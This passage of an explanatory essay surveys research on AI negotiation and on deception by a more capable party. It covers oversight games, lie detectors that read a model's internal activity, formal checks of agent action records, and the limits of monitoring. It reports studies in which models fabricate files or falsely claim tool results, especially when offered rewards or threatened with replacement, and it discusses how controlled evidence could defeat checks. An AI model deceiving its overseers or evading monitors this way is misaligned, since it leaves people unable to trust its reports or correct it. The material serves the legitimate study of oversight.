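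General mental ability seems to help negotiators more in finding deals that are good for both sides than in taking a larger share for themselves. *Sense and sensibility* (Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues, 2017) cites four earlier studies that found a small positive link between this ability and the two negotiators' combined gains. In one of them, ability was markedly related to combined gains when a deal could suit both sides, but made no difference when one side could gain only at the other's expense.

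Schlegel and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 65 pairs of people negotiated a job contract with eight terms. On two terms, whatever one person gained the other lost, and on another two both wanted the same thing. Each of the remaining four mattered more to one side than to the other, so a pair could do well by trading concessions. Participants earned money for good results. Their general mental ability had no detectable relation to what they earned, individually or as a pair. Those who were better at recognizing emotions reached deals with higher combined gains, but their counterparts received more of the benefit.

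The experiment was too small to detect weak effects reliably, and most of the participants were students, who probably differ less in ability than the whole population. It also can't show what would happen if one side were far outside the human range. We would expect a weak relationship among people if outside options mostly decide the split, but also if the differences among these people were too small to matter.

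### Project Deal

AI models let researchers vary a negotiator's ability while keeping everything else the same. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee received a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then advertised the goods and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

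Anthropic ran this market alongside three others that used the same people and goods but didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of the four markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because the same items were for sale in several markets, the researchers could estimate how much the choice of model affected the results.

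For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. People represented by Opus also made about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The estimated price differences may be somewhat too high, since they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

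Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for what they sold, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. In this market, having a better model mattered more than asking for tougher tactics.

The employees didn't seem to notice the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but chance could explain the difference. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When asked to rank their results without knowing which model they had, 17 ranked their Opus market higher and 11 their Haiku market.

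If the employees had ranked the two markets by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would have come up about a third of the time. So the rankings don't establish whether people could tell the difference. For the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, at least 20 of the 28 would have had to agree. Even if two thirds of all such people preferred the Opus results, a group of 28 would reach that number less than half the time.

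The fairness ratings are better evidence, but they measure whether people thought a deal was fair, not whether they noticed a worse price. Someone can notice that a used lamp sold for $12 instead of $14.50 and consider both prices fair. People ranking their results may also have cared more about which goods they got than about a few dollars. The experiment does show that a worse negotiator can cost people money without making them feel cheated. In the real market, each person took part in 5.4 deals on average, so a loss of about $2.50 on each would come to roughly $14. Anthropic could measure that loss only because it ran several markets at once, which an ordinary customer can't do.

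### Ability, patience and the size of the share

A stronger model doesn't always get the larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied 9,840 negotiations between AI models over supply contracts. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and the seller did not. The two had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. The study used nine models: a strong, a middling and a weak one each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

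Stronger models created more value. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the strong ones achieved 98.9 per cent of the maximum joint profit and the weak ones 91 per cent, before counting the cost of delay. The weak models also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strong ones never did. The weak models could have avoided these losses with simple arithmetic, because each model could calculate its own profit and had instructions to reject a loss.

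The division of the profit depended much less on ability. Instructions about how patient each side should be accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment produced, much as in Rubinstein's model. The split also varied by developer. When an AI model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got on average 40 per cent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model was highly capable, but it kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the other companies' best models.

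Among models from the same company, greater ability did bring a larger share, as in Project Deal. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini replaced the stronger GPT-5.2 as the buyer, facing the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. This loss was small compared with the effect of patience, which users can set in their instructions to an AI agent. A company using a weaker model could therefore gain by telling it to act as if it were in no hurry, although the best setting varied with the model and its role.

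Liang and Xu set every outside option to zero, so their experiment couldn't test Nash's prediction about outside options. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) varied them in negotiations over a house. In the basic version, the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Human pairs settled at a median of $230,000, the price Nash's rule predicts, while four small OpenAI models settled between $225,000 and $228,500. Shah and colleagues then made the outside options better or worse for one or both sides, and also varied the time pressure, but the models mostly failed to adjust. Given details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. These models are now old, but the results show that a negotiator must understand a good outside option to benefit from it.

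### Knowing what the other side wants

Information doesn't always benefit the side that has it either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of an Alibaba model negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms that included price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants fast delivery should offer it in exchange for a higher price.

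The model's written reasoning showed that it understood the other side's priorities early and accurately. But when only the seller had the list, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither side had one. The informed seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. The final deals depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on what the two sides valued. Requiring the model to name something to ask for in return before each offer did not make the deals more efficient.

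One possible reason is that developers train these models to be helpful, so a model may treat the other side's wishes as requests. If so, more intelligence wouldn't necessarily help, but a different kind of training might remove the weakness quickly, so future models may not negotiate this badly. The study still shows that understanding an opponent and taking advantage of that understanding are separate abilities, and a machine could be far ahead of us in the first but not the second.

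A weak negotiator may also fail to use a warning. Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, had AI models negotiate the sale of a used car with an asking price of $12,600. The seller had instructions to hide that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace. The guide price for the car without that fault was $10,990 to $12,540, so it was worth roughly $5,000 to $6,500. In some trials, another model warned the buyer when the seller seemed to be hiding something.

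A mid-sized buyer facing a much larger seller walked away in 41 per cent of trials with warnings and about 8 per cent without them. Even with warnings, the smallest buyer bought the car from the same seller in more than half of trials. When the buyer and the seller were both the large model, about 13 per cent of trials with warnings ended in a bad deal for the buyer. Warnings tended to lower the price in completed deals, but many buyers still paid well over what the car was worth. Each combination had only 100 trials, and Coffey and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance, but the rise from 8 to 41 per cent is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

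The smallest buyer could have done better with a fixed rule, such as never buying after a warning without an independent inspection. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that rejects any contract that would lose money. The weaker side can use such rules without arguing well or understanding its opponent, but they are reliable only if the inspector's report and the figures in the contract are true.

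## Deception by a more intelligent party, and when it cannot be detected

The seller of a car with a failing transmission can deceive a buyer in several ways. He can lie and say that the transmission is fine. He can mislead with a truth, such as "I drove it to the coast and back last month". Or he can avoid mentioning the transmission. A mechanic can expose the lie, but checking the trip would only confirm that it happened. If the seller says nothing, the buyer has no statement to check and has to think of asking about the transmission.

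A false statement isn't always deceptive. A seller who says a product has no faults may not know about one. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a statement as a lie only if it is false and the speaker believes it to be false. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception more broadly, as any false or misleading statement or action that misrepresents the situation in pursuit of a goal. Under either definition, detecting deception requires finding out what the other party knew as well as what is true.

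### Three meanings of "undetectable"

A deception can be undetectable in the weak sense that a particular observer overlooks it. A cashier may accept a forged banknote that a bank's machine would reject.

Deception can also be impossible to detect for any observer with limited ability. Suppose a lottery company claims to have drawn a million digits at random, but a program computed them from a secret 256-bit key. Someone who could try every possible key would find the one that produces those digits. But there are about 10⁷⁷ keys, and if the program is well designed, nobody knows a much faster method.

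Finally, a deception can be traceless, meaning that the evidence would be the same if there had been no deception. Suppose the buyer has only a written advertisement that doesn't mention the transmission, and the seller would have written the same words if he hadn't known about the fault. No reader, however intelligent, could tell from the advertisement whether he knew. The buyer would need other evidence, such as an old repair estimate.

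A deception would be undetectable in principle if it left no trace in anything anyone could ever examine. Clear examples involving a machine are hard to find, because a computer that deceives someone has to compute what to say, and the computation has physical effects. People might still be unable to record and interpret those effects.

The weaker side can use tracelessness too, as the verifier did with the secret coin toss in the interactive proof about two maps.

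### The argument from the gap

The case for thinking that a much more intelligent party could always deceive us runs as follows:

1. The more intelligent party can work out which checks the weaker party will make.
2. It controls the evidence that those checks examine.
3. The weaker party has no independent source of evidence.
4. The more intelligent party can therefore make the evidence look the same whether or not it is deceiving, and the weaker party can't detect the deception.

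If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it depends more on control of the evidence than on intelligence. A six-year-old who was alone with the biscuit tin can deceive a professor if nobody counted the biscuits. A brilliant thief may be unable to deceive a shopkeeper who has a camera. Intelligence still matters, because a cleverer thief is more likely to find a way to alter the recording, but how likely also depends on the camera's security, which people can examine separately.

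The premise about predicting checks is also weaker than it looks, because a check can include a random choice. Suppose an inspector examines 100 of a company's 1,000 invoices, chosen at random after the company has submitted them all. If 20 of the 1,000 are false, the inspector has only a 12 per cent chance of missing them all, even if the company knows exactly how the inspection works. Random checks are much less useful against a single false invoice, which the inspector will miss nine times out of ten. The inspector must also be able to recognize a false invoice, perhaps by calling the supplier, and that call is no help if the company controls the supplier's phone.

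### Deception without a gap in intelligence

An organism can deceive an animal without being much cleverer than it. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, such as reed warblers and meadow pipits, and the eggs resemble those of the host. Adult cuckoos also look like sparrowhawks, and this resemblance keeps the hosts away while the female lays. Some orchids, which have no brains, look and smell like female bees or wasps, and males that try to mate with the flowers carry pollen from one to the next.

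Natural selection produced these deceptions by trial and error. Hosts threw out eggs that looked foreign, so the cuckoos that survived came from eggs that resembled the hosts' own. Many hosts have in turn become better at recognizing foreign eggs. A deceiver doesn't have to understand its victim, as long as some process has adapted its signals to pass the victim's checks. Training an AI could be such a process if it rewarded answers that people found convincing, so an AI might become deceptive without becoming more intelligent than we are.

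People are also bad at recognizing other people's lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or aids. The judges correctly identified 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths, an average of 54 per cent, when guessing would give 50.

Such judgments are weak evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are lies. Judges with these success rates would correctly identify 47 of the lies but mistake 351 of the 900 truths for lies. Only 12 per cent of the statements they called lies would be lies, compared with 10 per cent of all the statements.

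*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested two explanations for this poor performance. People may rely on the wrong cues, or liars may give few reliable cues. A better observer could notice cues that people overlook, but if there are hardly any cues, even a far more intelligent observer would do little better with the same evidence. The study also found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, which would not help them detect a liar more competent than they are.

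The liars and judges in these experiments were all human, so the results show that deception can go undetected without a large gap in intelligence, but not what such a gap would add. The results also describe the special case in which people must judge someone as they speak. A detective who can check the story against phone records and a second witness is in a much better position.

### A judge who knows how the evidence was produced

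Economists have studied how far someone can influence a perfectly rational person by choosing what that person learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents the standard model. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants to give the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty.

In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), the prosecutor first chooses an investigation, such as which forensic tests to run. The judge learns which investigation he chose and how often it gives each result for guilty and for innocent people. She then sees the result, updates her estimate of guilt correctly, and gives the verdict that is more likely to be right.

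With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30 per cent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to every guilty defendant and also to three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The chance of guilt is then exactly one half, and the model assumes that the judge convicts in a tie. (If the investigation pointed to 29 innocent people instead, she would have a definite reason to convict.)

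| Investigation | Guilty people convicted (of 30) | Innocent people convicted (of 70) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the whole truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor, and the judge knows how it works | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Points to 60 innocent people, but the judge believes it points to 30 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would by revealing the truth, even though the judge knows he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. Yet she gives as many correct verdicts as she would with no evidence. However intelligent the prosecutor is, she can't do worse than that on average, because she could always ignore the result.

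Lying wouldn't help the prosecutor against a judge who understood his strategy. If she knows that he says "guilty" about everyone, she learns nothing from hearing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with such a judge could gain him more than their model allows. They also consider a prosecutor who can withhold test results but not falsify them. If the judge knows which tests he ran, being able to withhold results doesn't change the outcome, because she can treat his silence as a sign that the results were bad for him.

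The last row of the table, which isn't part of their model, shows what happens if the judge has a false belief about how the investigation produced the evidence. She reasons correctly from that belief, but gives 30 fewer correct verdicts than she would with no evidence. A more intelligent party could do this kind of damage without having to find a flaw in her reasoning.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the judge starts with a sound estimate, reasons correctly, knows every possibility that the evidence might bear on, and knows how the evidence was produced. The economist Karthik Tadepalli started an online discussion, *Bayesian Persuasion?* (2022), by asking whether the model could help people learn safely from a persuasive AI. One reply was that the harder problem is getting the AI to report truthfully, which the model assumes. Another was that an AI might find ways to make the judge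 stop reasoning correctly.

The evidence can also be entirely true and still mislead. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who explain facts that everyone already has. Their audience prefers explanations that fit the facts better. Suppose an investment fund trails the market for seven years and then beats it for three. If the results were luck, with an even chance each year, the probability of that exact sequence is 1 in 1,024. The fund's salesman says that a new strategy raised the chance of a good year from 10 to 90 per cent after year seven. On his account, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. His explanation fits the results about 357 times better than luck does, even if he made it up after seeing them.

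A more intelligent persuader could search through more explanations and find one that fits the facts better. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that explanations that fit better tend to change people's beliefs less, which limits this advantage. Hearing from a rival doesn't necessarily help the audience, because competition favours explanations that fit well, and when the truth involves a lot of luck, a false explanation may fit better than the true one. A buyer could protect herself by asking the salesman to predict the next ten years.

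### Games of deception between AI models

Researchers can use AI models to test what happens when the deceiver is more capable than the detector. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get away with something and a "Guard" tries to stop it. Each model had one Elo rating as a Houdini and another as a Guard. As a rough measure of general ability, the researchers used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and compared it with the model's two game ratings.

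One of the games was Mafia. Five villagers know that one other player belongs to the Mafia, but not who it is. Each night the Mafia player eliminates someone, and each day the survivors discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to remove. More capable models were better both at hiding as the Mafia player and at finding that player, but the improvement was greater in finding.

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers to a question, and a third judged which answer was correct. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same regardless of their ability. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth set neither side's rating changed much with ability.

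The Mafia result compares how fast detection and deception improve with general ability. It does not measure how a weak detector does against a strong deceiver, so it does not show that people have little to fear from cleverer deceivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 100 points of general ability add 60 points to a model's rating as a detector and 40 to its rating as a deceiver. If both sides gain 400 points of general ability, the detector's rating rises by 80 points more than the deceiver's. If only the deceiver gains them, its rating rises by 160 points while the detector's stays the same.

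Engels and colleagues used their fitted ratings to estimate how well a Guard could oversee a Houdini with 400 more points of general ability. On Chatbot Arena, a gap that size means the odds are ten to one that people prefer the stronger model's answer. The estimate allows for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps, the overseers would succeed in 13.5 per cent of cases in Mafia and 51.7 per cent in debate, where a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates were about 10 per cent in the other two games, which involved sabotaged code and a simulated escape.

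These are calculations from fitted lines, not results of games played at that gap. The researchers also tested only one version of Mafia, and their debates assume that the two debaters really oppose each other. Two advanced models might instead cooperate to fool the judge, who would then lose the independent source of evidence that makes debate useful. Even so, the different slopes are good evidence that the effect of a gap depends on the task, so people who design checks can choose tasks where extra ability helps the detector more than the deceiver.

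### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can record the calculations inside an AI as it answers, which nobody can do with a car salesman. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, three of which used this internal information. In the simpler test, they told 31 models to lie about trivia that the models answered correctly under neutral instructions. The largest model had about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

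All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The argument from the gap would lead us to expect the opposite. One possible reason is that a more capable model represents more clearly whether its own answer is honest, which makes dishonesty easier to detect.

The detectors did much worse on models that the researchers had trained to conceal something. One such model believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When the user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, which revealed the belief it was concealing.

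The table gives the three internal detectors' median scores. Each score is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers judged honest, so chance is 0.5. The human judges in Bond and DePaulo's review scored 0.54 by the same measure, though on very different lies.

| What the detector examines | Models told to lie | Models trained to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
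| Internal activity when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Leaning towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector was another AI that read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. It scored 0.82 on the models trained to conceal, partly because the researchers had kept only the cases in which the written reasoning revealed the belief. Training was not the only cause of the drop, since two of the internal detectors did badly on the gender secret even when the model was only following instructions to keep it.

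Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They tested the effect of capability only on models instructed to lie, so nobody knows whether detection also gets easier as models trained to conceal become more capable. Other results conflict. *Rift* (2026) reports that lies remained distinguishable from truths in models' internal activity even when the models were told to hide them, whereas *Seamless Deception* (2026) found that larger models are better at concealing what they know.

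All such experiments share a difficulty that Cooney and colleagues describe as a circularity. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they already know to be lies. To know that a model is lying, they need some other way of finding out what it believes. Their examples can therefore include only lies that some existing method can detect. A detector could score 100 per cent on these examples and still miss every lie that existing methods can't detect.

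### Checking what a machine did

Some checks don't depend on whether a machine sounds honest. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines a record of an AI agent's actions. In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris within a budget of $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. A language model extracts the prices and dates from the record, and an ordinary logic program checks them against the rules. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel starts a day too early.

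The system ignores the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse has no effect on the logic program. To test it, Zhou and colleagues used agents that sometimes invented results after failing at a task, for example by creating fake files. The agents and the judges were Alibaba models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For AI judges that only read the record, accuracy fell as the agents got larger, from 78–85 per cent with the smallest to 62–71 per cent with the largest. With the formal checks, accuracy stayed between 91 and 96 per cent, even when the smallest model was judging the largest.

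A weaker party can detect deception by a stronger one if it breaks the problem into simple questions and leaves the logic to a reliable program. In separate tests, elaborate deceptions were easier to detect than simple omissions because they left more traces. But a panel of three AI models supplied the correct answers in these experiments, so the 91 per cent accuracy measures agreement with the panel. A deception that the whole panel missed would count as honest behaviour. Most of the system's remaining errors occurred when it translated the user's wishes into rules or extracted facts from the record. If an agent could alter the record, the logic program would apply the rules correctly to false facts.

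The chance of being checked may also affect whether a machine deceives. Xu and colleagues gave nine recent models 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral version and in one that added a reason or an opportunity to deceive, such as a reward or the threat of replacement. In one example, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and a deceptive agent claims to have downloaded it. These additions raised the deception rate by an average of 42 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in about 2 per cent of the neutral versions in each group of tasks, but in 32 to 48 per cent of the others.

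More capable models were not consistently more or less deceptive. They generally deceived less when reporting what their tools had done, but tended slightly to deceive more in programming. In long projects, most models deceived so often when given an inducement that the effect of capability was hard to see.

| Deception rate with an inducement | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on tools | 67% | 36% |
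| Programming | 28% | 64% |
| Long projects | 97% | 83% |

Across all nine models, deception was least common in software engineering (37 per cent with an inducement), where anyone can run a program to see whether it works. It was above 70 per cent in medicine, law and finance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the ease of checking may explain the difference, though these fields differ in many other ways. Their experiment measured how often the models deceived, but not how skilfully they did it. The AI that judged the results had all the relevant facts and agreed with human reviewers 97 per cent of the time, so an informed observer would notice these deceptions.

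### Model size and persuasion

A deceiver also has to be believed, and the largest study of AI persuasion found that larger models were only modestly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

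Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with 1.59 more points of opinion change. If this trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 4.8 points. Two same-sized versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. A small model that the researchers trained to choose persuasive replies matched or beat one version of GPT-4o.

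The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and more of those claims were false than with less persuasive models. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

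*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested deception more directly. People took an online quiz for a reward while either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a right or a wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, even though the human persuaders earned money for succeeding, and people gave fewer correct answers when it argued for wrong ones. Its advantage may come from writing with more conviction. Unlike the human persuaders, it became less persuasive over repeated interactions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was weaker than people at many tasks, so a machine doesn't need to be more intelligent overall to mislead them on a particular question.

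### From today's gaps to a thousandfold one

The gaps in these experiments are small compared with those that forecasters describe. The largest agents that Zhou and colleagues tested had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest judge, and the 400-point gap in the oversight estimates is a third of the gap that corresponds to odds of a thousand to one. Estimating how oversight would fare across the larger gap means assuming that the lines Engels and colleagues fitted stay straight. Their own theory gives a reason to doubt this, because it includes a saturation point and a level of ability below which a player can't play at all.

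A far more intelligent machine might also deceive people by using facts that nobody else has discovered, just as an air conditioner uses physics that people in the tenth century did not know. The models in these experiments learned from human writing, and their testers knew in advance what a deception would look like. No test with today's models can measure how often this other kind of deception would happen.

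Protections that don't depend on ability are easier to extend to a large gap in intelligence. A machine a thousand times smarter than an inspector has no better chance than a person does of guessing which invoices will be chosen truly at random. It also can't change a record it has no way to reach. Its intelligence might help it predict a poor random number generator or break into the system that stores the record, so the security of those systems would matter more than how well people judge honesty.

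Deceiving repeatedly is riskier than deceiving once. If each deception has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, and the chances are independent, someone who deceives 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of being caught at least once. A more intelligent party might lower the 5 per cent or deceive less often. If one successful deception could do irreversible harm, a good chance of discovering a later one would offer little protection.
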